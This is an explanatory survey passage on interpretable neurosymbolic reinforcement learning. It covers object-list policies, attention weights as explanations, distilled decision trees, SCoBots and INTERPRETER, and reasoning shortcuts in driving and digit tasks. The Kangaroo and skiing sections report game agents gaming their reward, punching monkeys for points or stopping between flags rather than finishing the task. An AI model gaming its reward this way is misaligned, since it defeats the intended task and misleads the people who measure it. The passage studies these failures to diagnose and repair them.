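*W* ← *W* + δ ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*)

If a jump turned out better than expected, δ is positive and the rules that favoured jumping gain weight.

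Delfosse and colleagues compared NUDGE with a neural agent that received the same object information. NUDGE scored higher in a game about eating small fish and avoiding big ones, varied less between runs in GetOut, and learned faster in Loot, a game of keys and chests. The gap was much wider when they changed the games after training:

| Change to the game | Random play | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
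| GetOut with five enemies and a larger world | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot with new chest colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |
| Fish game where colour matters instead of size | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |

In the fish game, a person first replaced the condition about size with one about colour. The neural agent can't be edited this way, so this row shows the benefit of being able to change a rule, not that the policy can adapt unaided. The researchers also designed the three games to require logical reasoning, wrote the predicates themselves, and took the objects from the game software instead of detecting them in images. Later systems loosened some of these restrictions. SCoBots uses decision trees, BlendRL mixes rules with a neural policy, and INSIGHT learns perception together with the symbolic policy.

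A person can read both NUDGE's input and its rules, but its decisions also depend on the weights it learns for those rules. In Loot, the same rules scored 5.66 with trained weights and 0.51 with every weight set to 1, which is no better than random play. The rule names can also be misleading. The researchers added them for clarity, but one rule for the fish game is named "up_to_eat" even though its conditions require the other fish to be *bigger* than the agent, and bigger fish are the ones to avoid. A person can find this mismatch by reading the rule's conditions.

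### Attention over a list

A transformer also accepts a list of any length, but it combines the entries with learned arithmetic instead of rules. For each entry, it calculates three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query of entry *i* with the key of every entry *j* to get a set of weights, then uses them to average the values:

α_ij = exp(*q_i* · *k_j* / √*d*) / Σ_m exp(*q_i* · *k_m* / √*d*)

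*h_i* = Σ_j α_ij *v_j*

Here *d* is the length of each query and key, and *h_i* is the output for entry *i*. The attention weights α are positive and add up to 1.

Take three objects near the delivery vehicle, with *d* = 64, so that √*d* = 8. Suppose one query produces these dot products, and each value is a single number:

| Object | Dot product | Divided by 8 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
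|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 7 |
| Pedestrian | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 10 |
| Parked van | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

The output is 0.665 × 7 + 0.245 × 10 + 0.090 × 0 ≈ 7.1. A real transformer does this for every entry, with several sets of queries, keys and values ("heads") in each of several layers.

Moving the pedestrian to the top of the list changes the order of the outputs but not their values, because each output is a sum over the same three objects, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. To choose an action, the policy of Derstroff and colleagues averages the final outputs, (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃)/3. This step, called pooling, gives the same result in any order. *Slot-MPC* (2026), a robot-control method, instead adds one learned entry that gathers information from the objects and produces the action.

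A policy can lose this property by accident or by choice. PlanT 2.0 adds numbers to each entry based on its position in the list. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) found in *Attention Is Not Relevance* that reordering the same objects usually had a small effect, but in the worst 1% of cases the planned speed changed by more than 2 metres per second. The order carries no information about the road, so this sensitivity to it is a defect.

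### How well do these policies work?

PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating a rule-based driver in about 500,000 simulated samples. On a set of medium-length routes, it scored 74.7, slightly above the rule-based driver's 73. On longer routes with harder situations, it scored 28.6, while the rule-based driver scored 61.55. Its score on these longer routes was 13.4 when its training data left out the town used for testing.

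All these scores come from tests that used a perfect object list from the simulator. When Renz and colleagues tested the 2022 version, it scored 81 with that list and 58 when a network produced the list from cameras and laser measurements. The network also had a narrower field of view, so detection errors account for only part of the drop.

A hand-specified choice of coordinates can matter more than the type of network. Derstroff and colleagues compared positions on the screen with positions relative to an important object, usually the player's character. On 13 Atari games, switching to relative positions raised their transformer's score from 0.54 to 1.10 and a fixed-size network's from 0.62 to 0.77, where 1 is human performance. With screen positions, the transformer was no better than the simpler network, and both did worse than a policy that used raw pixels (0.69).

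The relative version also performed just as well when the whole scene shifted across the screen, while the transformer with screen positions lost half its performance. But someone has to pick the reference object. In a game of tag, the policy caught 22.4 targets per episode with the player as the reference and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object as the reference. That policy had trained with five irrelevant objects and did equally well with none or ten, so it could handle lists of different lengths. Its object detection was perfect in every test.

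Other recent policies give the transformer a list that people can't read. *SegDAC* (2025) divides an image into segments and represents each by an average of a vision network's internal numbers. A person can see which patch of the image an entry came from, but not what its numbers mean. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses learned entries, and guides attention towards the objects that matter for the action.

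### Are attention weights an explanation?

An engineer can change one entry in a readable list and see how the plan responds. Gerstenecker and colleagues did this with PlanT 2.0. When they moved roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still planned to swerve. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign in front of them, it planned to drive straight on. The model had evidently learned to respond to the cones rather than to a blocked lane.

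They also rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The rule-based driver turned out of its lane only when the road was clear, so in the training data a turned car always meant a clear road. Nobody could have found this by reading the list, because every entry was correct.

Reading the attention weights would be an easier way to find out which objects the policy had used. Renz and colleagues reported in 2022 that this worked. When the rule-based driver received information about only the vehicle to which PlanT gave the most attention, it kept 96.8% of its normal score, compared with 29% when it received information about only the nearest vehicle.

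Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested more directly whether attention identifies the objects relevant to PlanT 2.0's plan. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed one object at a time and counted it as relevant if the planned speed or path changed by more than reordering the list could explain. On a straight single-lane road with one relevant object, attention identified it 98.3% of the time. With two relevant objects, it identified only about 48% of them. Attention also flagged many irrelevant objects. Even at a stricter setting, when it singled out one object on a single-lane road, that object was relevant only 28% of the time.

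The two results are compatible. The rule-based driver brakes for a single vehicle, so the 2022 test could not reveal a failure to identify a second one. The removal test can also miss relevant cars, because if either of two cars alone would make the policy brake, removing them one at a time changes nothing.

The three-object example shows that an object's attention weight can be a poor guide to its effect on the output. Removing the car ahead, which has by far the largest weight, increases the other weights and moves the output only from 7.1 to 7.3. Removing only the pedestrian lowers it to 6.2, and removing only the van, which has a weight of just 0.09, raises it to 7.8. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each, which makes it even harder to infer an object's effect from its weight.

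### Replacing attention with a program

Another approach replaces the attention weights with something a person can read. Inala, Yang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Neurosymbolic Transformers for Multi-Agent Communication*, mainly to save bandwidth. Their simulated robots have to reach their goals without colliding. Each robot has a rough estimate of where the others are but not where they are going, so it has to request that information. Attention weights are never exactly zero, so with a transformer, every robot needs a message from every other robot.

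Their method has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a transformer in which every robot receives every message.
2. A random search looks for a short program that picks which robots to ask. It rewards programs that lead to the same actions as the transformer and penalises those that make any one robot handle many messages.
3. The program's choices override the attention. Messages from robots it didn't pick get a weight of zero, and the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1. If the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the program picks the last two robots, they become 0.75 and 0.25.
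4. Further training adapts the transformer to the new weights.

One resulting program has two rules: ask the nearest robot at an angle of at least −1.85 radians, and ask a random robot at least 3.41 units away. The nearest robot is the most likely to cause a collision, and the distant one belongs to a group coming the other way. The random choice spreads the requests across more robots. When the researchers instead kept only the largest attention weights, many robots asked the same few.

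Inala and colleagues tested the program on three tasks. In two, groups of robots had to cross paths or move around a grid, and the program did about as well as the full transformer with far fewer messages. It did worse without the retraining in step 4. In the third task, the robots had to divide a set of goals among themselves. The program did slightly worse than the full transformer and about as well as asking the nearest robots, though it put less load on the busiest robot.

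The zeros guarantee that a message from a robot the program didn't pick has no effect on the action. Ordinary attention can't ensure this. But the program only chooses which robots to ask. The messages are still lists of numbers, and a neural network still decides how to move.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, extended the idea to language models. They had one language model write short Python programs that imitate the attention heads of others. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three models raised their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 16% on average. On question-answering tests, the models still performed adequately with programs replacing 30% to 40% of their heads. However, in two of the models, deleting the same heads did about as little harm until a third to a half of the heads were gone. Many of the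 heads that were easiest to turn into readable code therefore had little effect that the tests could detect.

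## What can a person inspect and change in the symbolic part?

Readable symbols help with safety only if people can use them. An engineer might want to read why a policy chose an action, trace a past failure to its cause, edit a rule, or test what the policy would do in a different situation. A policy can be good for one of these tasks and poor for another.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots), which play Atari games and can be inspected and corrected by people.

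### From image to decision tree

A SCoBot chooses an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects, each with a class, a current and previous position, a size, a colour and sometimes an orientation.
2. A relation extractor computes quantities such as the distance between two objects along each axis, or an object's speed. People chose these functions, which have no learned parameters.
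3. An action selector picks the action from those quantities. It starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, which reinforcement learning trains. An algorithm then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. This copying is called distillation.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree returned "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

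The tree depends more on the hand-written relations than the network does. When the researchers removed them and left only the raw object properties, the network did noticeably worse in one game out of nine, while the tree did worse in six. A network can calculate a distance from two positions, which is impossible for a tree that tests one number at a time.

People can also delete objects, properties, relations or actions before training. The researchers called the resulting agents "guided" SCoBots.

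### The wrong paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the best possible score is 21 to 0. An unguided SCoBot won by an average of 17.2 points and a network trained on raw pixels won by 16.4, with no sign of a fault in either score.

The researchers then looked at the tree's path for one moment of play. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

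This works because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle's height may even be the more reliable signal.

The researchers also had importance maps for the pixel network, showing which parts of an image most affect a decision. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player. But such maps don't show how the network uses what they highlight.

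To check, the researchers made the opponent invisible while it went on playing as before:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on pixels | 16.4 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 | About as bad as random play |
| SCoBot trained without the opponent in its list | 17.5 | Still able to play |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports a gentler test in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. The average score of pixel-trained networks fell from 16.0 to −12.6. Networks trained on the altered game scored 18.1, so the change hadn't made the game harder to win.

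The fix was to delete the opponent from the object list and train again. This is a strong fix because no later stage can use an object that isn't in the list. However, the agent can no longer aim away from the opponent. The guided agent compensated by hitting steep shots that are hard to return.

Delfosse and colleagues described the fault as previously unknown, but two earlier papers had reported signs of it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that agents trained in a custom version of Pong did no better than random against a human or a less predictable opponent, and suggests the same cause. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) includes an importance map in which a strong Pong agent paid attention to little except its own paddle, "not even the ball". The paper's explanation is that the game is so predictable that the agent hardly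 needs to look.

A delivery vehicle could pick up the same habit. If the car in the next lane stopped at every red light during training, a learned tree might test that car's speed instead of "light-is-red". The vehicle would then drive correctly as long as the other car obeyed the light, but it would follow a driver who ran it.

### When the reward is the problem

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that instead. Unguided SCoBots scored 2,777, close to the human score of 3,035, without finishing the level.

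The researchers added a reward for moving towards the joey, which they could write in a few lines because the object list contains the kangaroo's position. Guided SCoBots then completed the level every time and scored 4,050. The tree's rules were consistent with the original reward, so editing them directly would have left the underlying problem, the reward itself, in place.

Hand-written rewards can go wrong too. For the skiing game, the researchers first added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. They had to add a second reward for speed, and the score then rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided agents and −4,336 for humans.

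Guidance also lowered the score in Boxing, where the guided agent scored 69 and the unguided one 97, presumably because the researchers had deleted something useful.

### What happens when a network has to find the objects?

All of these results come from nine Atari games, with three training runs per agent. The main experiments did not test learned perception, because the object lists came from OCAtari, a tool that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory.

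One experiment simulated imperfect perception by hiding objects 5% of the time and randomly shifting their positions, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Agents learned about as well as they did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. The experiment did not test the tree, because these agents used the neural action selector. It also tested only random errors, which are easier to cope with than systematic ones, such as a detector always missing the ball near the edge of the screen.

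Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the memory-reading tool with a learned object extractor. It finds objects without labelled examples, sorts them into clusters by appearance, and uses a few labelled images only to name the clusters. The researchers distilled the action selector into if-then rules instead of a tree. These are the scores for the setup in which the complete system did best in each game:

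| Source of objects | Action selector | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game memory | Network | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Game memory | Rules | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Learned extractor | Network | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Learned extractor | Rules | 14.4 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the complete system lost a few points and still beat the human score of 9.3. In Boxing, it lost almost half of its score. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

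In a third game, Skiing, the extractor classified many trees as the player, so the symbol "player" often referred to the wrong object. The researchers didn't train an agent on that game because its delayed rewards make it hard to learn even with good perception.

### Does the tree do what the network did?

Reading a distilled tree tells an engineer about the tree. If the network is what actually drives the vehicle, the tree is informative only to the extent that the two agree. The usual measure of this is fidelity:

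fidelity = (test states in which tree and network choose the same action) / (all test states)

The simplest way to get a faithful tree is to record the network playing and fit a tree to its choices. But when the tree then plays, its small mistakes lead to situations that the network never got into, and the tree has no examples of what to do there. A method called DAgger addresses this:

1. The network plays, and the algorithm fits a first tree to its choices.
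2. The tree plays, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The algorithm looks up what the network would have done in each of those states, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineer keeps the tree that performs best.

VIPER, the algorithm behind the SCoBots' trees, also gives each state a weight:

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

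Here *V*(*s*) is the expected future reward if the network chooses the action, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected future reward if the agent first takes action *a* and the network takes over afterwards. The weight is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action instead of the network's. For the delivery vehicle, the worst action might lose 0.01 on an empty road and 0.5 at a red light. Training then counts a failure to copy the network at the light 50 times as heavily. Without weights, a tree could reach 99% fidelity by copying the network on the empty road and still get the junction wrong.

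High fidelity doesn't mean that a policy is good, either. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled several agents for the game MsPacman, one of which took the same action at every recorded step. A decision tree with no tests, which always outputs that action, would copy the agent perfectly on those steps.

Rules distilled from a network can perform much worse than the network itself. In one of Grandien and colleagues' Pong setups, a network with perfect object data scored 17.0, and the rules extracted from it scored −15.8. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies. These almost always matched the original networks on simple control problems, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. On Atari, trees tended to do better than the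 other types of small policy.

One way to avoid the fidelity problem is to discard the network and use the tree as the policy. The engineer then reads the same policy that runs, but accepts any performance lost in distillation.

### Reading a decision

Kohler and colleagues, following earlier work by Zachary Lipton, distinguish working out one of a policy's actions by hand from reading the whole policy. A person can work out an action from a large decision tree even when the tree is too big to understand as a whole, because each action depends on only a few of its tests. A balanced tree with 64 possible outcomes contains 63 tests but needs only six to reach an action.

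Some useful trees are very small. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, which distills a network into a short Python program. The program's tests can compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. One Pong program has about half a dozen conditions and scores 15.5. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original network in six of eight Atari games, but could not control two of the four simulated robots.

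Other symbolic policies can be read but are hard to understand. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sets lack interpretability because they contain many rules with long conditions, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply at once.

Researchers have been slow to test whether people actually understand these policies better. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises earlier work for claiming that tree policies are more interpretable without testing this on people. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) still lists controlled user studies as future work.

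In the INTERPRETER study, nineteen machine learning practitioners rated four kinds of Pong policy from 0 to 10 for qualities such as interpretability and trust, and INTERPRETER came first. But they were told in the questionnaire that they didn't have to read the policies carefully, so the ratings measure whether a policy looks readable, not whether anyone can use it to predict an action.

A better test is to give people a policy and a situation and ask what the policy will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes such a test with 15 participants, who compared a tree, a list of rules and a simplified network. The policies balanced a pole on a cart, which involves only four numbers and two actions, so success there would be weak evidence about larger policies. Qian and colleagues ran the same kind of test with policies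 for Atari games. Their trees take 16 features computed by a neural network as input, and a person can correctly follow a branching rule on one of those features without knowing what the feature stands for.

The most informative study tested whether readable policies help people complete a task. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 50 people in five groups of ten played a cooking game with an AI teammate. Two groups had the same teammate, but only one group could look at its decision tree between rounds. Seeing the tree made no measurable difference to the team's score, though with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The trees had only two or three leaves, so their size wasn't the obstacle.

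### Tracing a past failure

A SCoBot's choice depends only on the last few frames, so an investigator who has the object list can follow one path through the decision tree and see which test produced a bad action. For a policy with a longer memory, the investigator would also need a record of how the tracked state changed.

Deciding which stage was at fault is harder. Grandien and colleagues could do this by replacing the extracted objects with the true ones. In Boxing, the learned extractor alone lowered the score by 28 points and the rules alone by about 2, but together they lowered it by 41. That suggests the rules handle bad input worse than the network does, though scores varied enough between episodes that the extra 11 points could be chance.

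This kind of comparison is impossible with a single network that maps pixels to actions, and it is probably the clearest advantage of a staged design. But it needs a record of what was really there. A game keeps that record in memory, while after a road accident someone has to reconstruct it from video and other evidence.

None of these user studies asked people to find the cause of a failure. The evidence that readable policies help people do this comes from researchers examining systems they had built.

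### Editing a rule

The SCoBot repairs changed the inputs or the reward and then required new training. INTERPRETER's programs can be edited more directly. Its Pong program tested the opponent's height in one place. When the ball was far enough to the left, the agent moved down if the opponent's vertical coordinate was at most 0.25, and up otherwise. The researchers replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test. The program then played ordinary Pong as well as before and no longer failed when the opponent stood still.

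They also edited a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine is meant to rescue divers but earns points for shooting enemies. They added a rule at the top that sends the submarine up when it has a diver to deliver, which raised the share of games with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%. The new rule also overrides every rule below it, including the ones for dealing with sharks, so an engineer would want to check what else changed before using an edit like this on anything that matters.

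In both cases the editors were experts who already knew what was wrong. Paleja and colleagues let ordinary participants edit their teammate's decision tree between rounds. In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, participants who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and their scores improved over the four rounds. Participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more. In a second kitchen, where the players had to pass each other ingredients, editing brought no significant benefit.

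A neural teammate that nobody could read or edit beat every tree-based group in that second kitchen. In the first, it beat every group except the editors, and its difference from them wasn't significant. The comparison is partly unfair because the neural teammate started out better. With simulated partners, it had scored 403 to the tree's 315 in one kitchen and 295 to 171 in the other. But an engineer choosing between the two designs would face the same gap and would have to ask whether people's edits can make up for it.

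### Testing a counterfactual

A counterfactual test changes one thing about a situation to see whether the action changes. Editing an entry in the object list, as in the roadworks test on PlanT 2.0, tests only the steps after perception. To test perception too, the engineer has to change the world or a simulation of it.

Changing a simulation can be fiddly. Atari games come without source code, so the HackAtari researchers had to work out which memory cells control which objects. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells. Overwriting one has no effect because the game immediately restores the old value.

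The invisible-opponent test required no symbols and worked just as well on the pixel network as on the SCoBot, but the idea of hiding the opponent came from the tree. An engineer could change countless things about a game, and even more about a street. An engineer who can read a rule that mentions the wrong object knows where to start.

The tree did not prevent the fault. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that reasoning about objects isn't enough to separate the ball from a paddle that always moves with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that both symbolic and neural agents fail on simplified versions of other games.

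### Are auditable robots auditable?

Wickramarachchi and colleagues illustrate their 2026 proposal with the screw-driving robot and promise "auditable" behaviour for robots. The claim is more convincing for some of the four jobs than for others.

Their planner's decisions should be easy to read. It looks up the torque limit, whether the screw fits the hole, and which screwdriver to use. These are short questions with definite answers, much simpler than a 64-node program for an Atari game. Given the result from the cooking game, it is unclear whether seeing these decisions would help factory staff do their jobs better.

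The symbolic part also looks manageable to edit. To lower the torque limit, a person changes one number in a table, and the effect on the planner is predictable. The lower limit might leave some screws too loose, which a check of the finished parts could reveal.

Tracing a failure is harder than the proposal suggests. An investigator can use the log to trace the screw's M3 thread to the vision model, but can't read how the model reached that result. The skill that moves the arm can also be a neural network. The design keeps updating its networks, planning heuristics and tables from experience, so the investigator would also need to know which version of each was running when the part broke.

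The proposal helps least with counterfactual tests. The planner checks each plan against the rules but does not check the facts it is given. If the vision model had learned to recognise M3 screws by their usual tray, the log would look normal, just as the Pong scores did. To find the fault, someone would have to put a different size of screw in that tray and see whether the robot still reported M3.

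## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

If the screw-driving robot had learned to recognise M3 screws by their tray, training it on pictures of M3 screws in other trays would correct the mistake. In a reasoning shortcut, the system gives correct outputs that obey its rules, but its symbols stand for the wrong things. This can be harder to correct, because sometimes more data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake.

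Shortcuts arise because labelling every symbol in every image is expensive. Designers often label only the final output, such as "stop" or "go", and train the network to find symbols that give this output under the written rules. Several sets of symbols may give the correct output, and training does not favour the one the designer intended.

### Two sums and sixty ways to read them

Marconato and colleagues use handwritten digits to explain the problem. A network reads one digit at a time, and a written rule adds the two readings. The training set contains two examples, each labeled only with the sum: a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labeled 5.

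The network could learn to read all four digits correctly, or it could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. With these misreadings, the first sum is 3 + 6 = 9 and the second is 1 + 4 = 5. Both match their labels, so training does not correct the misreadings. The mistake appears only with a new pair, such as 4 and 2, for which the system would answer 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 6.

There are 60 readings that fit the two examples. The network can read the 4 as any of the ten digits, as long as it reads the 5 as whatever brings the total to 9. The 3 and the 2 have to add up to 5, which allows six options, and 10 × 6 = 60. Only one of these is right. More informative labels or well-chosen examples reduce the number:

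| What the training labels give | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sums and the products | 4 |
| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus two more examples: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

In the last row, 5 + 5 = 10 determines how the network must read the 5, which determines the 4. Then 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, which determines the 2. Sums and products together still allow a wrong reading, because a network that swaps 4 and 5 gets the correct sum, 9, and the correct product, 20. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly say that this combination also leaves only the correct reading.

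### Pedestrians and red lights

A car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go, can do so correctly even if its network reports pedestrians as red lights. The network could also swap the two symbols:

| What is really there | What the network reports | Action under the rule | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
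| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The action is right in every row, and the table covers every possible combination, so no number of additional street scenes labelled "stop" or "go" would expose the swap.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, tested whether complete data prevents shortcuts. They trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system to add digits, using every possible pair, and to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. For each system and task, they collected 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Shortcuts appeared in 83% to 100% of these runs. When they made the network process each digit or bit separately, the rate fell to zero.

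Processing each digit separately works for addition because a network that sees both digits at once can, for example, report them in the wrong order without changing the sum. A street scene is harder to divide up, because either someone has to supply a box around each object or a detector has to find the boxes, and the detector will make mistakes.

The swap becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose engineers reuse the network unchanged in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the ambulance cross a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. If a pedestrian steps out during an emergency, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the rule allows the ambulance to drive on.

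When the car stops for a pedestrian, its log wrongly records a red light as the reason. An engineer who edits the rule for red lights may therefore change how the car responds to pedestrians. This weakens one of the main attractions of symbolic policies, the ability to edit a rule and predict the effect.

### A definition, and a way to count

Let *g* be the list of facts that are true in a scene and *c* the list that the network reports. The written rules are a function β that gives the correct output for any list. A second function, α, describes how the network's reports relate to the truth, so that α(*g*) = *c*. If every symbol means what its name says, α(*g*) = *g* for every scene. A reasoning shortcut is an α that differs from this for at least one *g* but still satisfies

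β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is therefore

(number of α in *A* that satisfy this condition) − 1

where *A* is the set of all mappings the network is able to learn, and the −1 removes the correct one.

In this formula, Marconato and colleagues found four conditions that determine whether shortcuts exist. The first is the **knowledge**, β. With two yes-or-no facts, written as 0 or 1, a rule that outputs 2*c₁* + *c₂* gives a different number for each combination, so no shortcuts are possible. A rule that outputs "*c₁* or *c₂*" gives the same answer for three of the four combinations. The **data** matter because each new combination of facts adds another equation for α to satisfy. The **flexibility of the network** determines the size of *A*, which is why separate processing helped. Finally, the **training objective** can reject some mappings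 that get the labels right. For example, designers can require a second network to rebuild the image from the symbols. This penalises a network that reads both 2 and 5 as "4", because the symbol no longer determines which digit to draw, but it doesn't penalise a network that swaps the names of two digits.

If *M* lists lead to the same output, they multiply the number of mappings by *M*^*M*, provided that the data cover all of them and the network can learn any mapping. In the driving example, three lists lead to "stop" and one to "go", so there are 3³ × 1¹ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the example also has a symbol for a green light, and the car may go only when the light is green and there is no red light or pedestrian, then seven lists lead to "stop" and the number of mappings rises to 7⁷ = 823,543.

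The count covers only networks that always give the same report for the same facts. A network could instead split its probability evenly between two wrong lists. For systems based on probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under the same assumptions, every shortcut that splits its probability is a mixture of counted ones, so a count of zero rules out both kinds.

### Checking the rules before training

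Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, because the number of shortcuts depends on the rules and on which combinations of facts the data contain. A tool called countrss translates these conditions into a logical formula with one solution for each possible mapping, and a solver estimates the number of solutions.

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a solver to determine whether the rules allow any mapping other than the intended one. In their first example, a network has to assign the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four images, using each digit once. The only constraints are that the first and fourth images add up to 3, and so do the second and third. Eight assignments fit. If a person fixes the second image as 1, the third must be 2, and two assignments remain, because the first and fourth can still trade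 places. (The paper gives the remaining number as four, which is correct only if two images may share a digit.)

When the solver finds a shortcut, Takemura and colleagues' repair algorithm adds a constraint that excludes it and checks again. Each round removes at least one wrong mapping, so the process always ends. But they also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so the check may become impractically slow for large vocabularies. Someone also has to know that each added constraint is true.

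A solver can show that the rules permit a shortcut, but not that a particular network uses one. To check a network, engineers need images labelled with the true symbols, from which they can build a confusion matrix. If the network had swapped pedestrians and red lights, the matrix would have large counts in the two cells where one is reported as the other. Without such labels, engineers can train several networks and compare their symbols. If the networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but even if they agree, they may all have made the same mistake.

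### What the remedies cost

The best test so far on real driving images uses BDD-OIA, a set of frames from car cameras. The system must choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) based on 21 yes-or-no symbols. Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic and guarantees that its actions follow the written rules. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of reported items that are correct with the share of true items that the system found.

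| What training used | Actions | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and an entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action labels and symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| All three | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The entropy term rewards the network for using all the values of its symbols about equally often, to keep it from mapping everything to a few combinations. It adds almost no overhead and helped a little.

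Symbol labels helped much more, but they lowered the action score by about 3 points. A developer who looked only at the action score would therefore choose a version with much worse symbols. Even with labels, the symbols scored only about 60. Shortcuts can't fully explain this, because some of the labels were bad. In many left-turn scenes, the annotators had marked the facts that justify turning left as absent.

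Labelling also takes a lot of work. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut would require labelled examples of every combination of symbols, and 21 yes-or-no symbols have about 2.1 million combinations. Vision-language models can produce labels with little effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these models sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

**Prototypes** need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a network to turn each image into a point in space. Each symbol's prototype is the average position of a few labelled examples, and the probability of each symbol for a new image depends on the squared distances from the image's point to the prototypes. If these squared distances are 1 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", and there are no other symbols, the probability of "pedestrian" is *e*⁻¹/(*e*⁻¹ + *e*⁻³) ≈ 0.88. To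 learn a shortcut, the network would have to move its points away from the labelled examples, and training penalises this.

With one labelled example per symbol, this method raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 4 to 96 on a digit task and from 25 to 94 on a task with geometric shapes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA. The method assumes that images of the same thing form a cluster, which is more plausible for images of a single digit than for street scenes where a pedestrian fills a small corner of the frame. Marconato and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review of remedies that neither prototypes nor symbol labels removed all shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

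With **extra tasks**, a shortcut has to satisfy several rules at once. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that systems trained only on sums scored 0 at reading the digits, while systems trained on sums and products scored at least 98. The car's network could also be trained to predict what an ambulance should do in each scene. Swapping pedestrians and red lights would then produce wrong answers during training, and four of the 27 mappings would remain. The three wrong ones confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which makes no difference under the car's rule or the ambulance's. Somebody would have to collect and label the ambulance's decisions.

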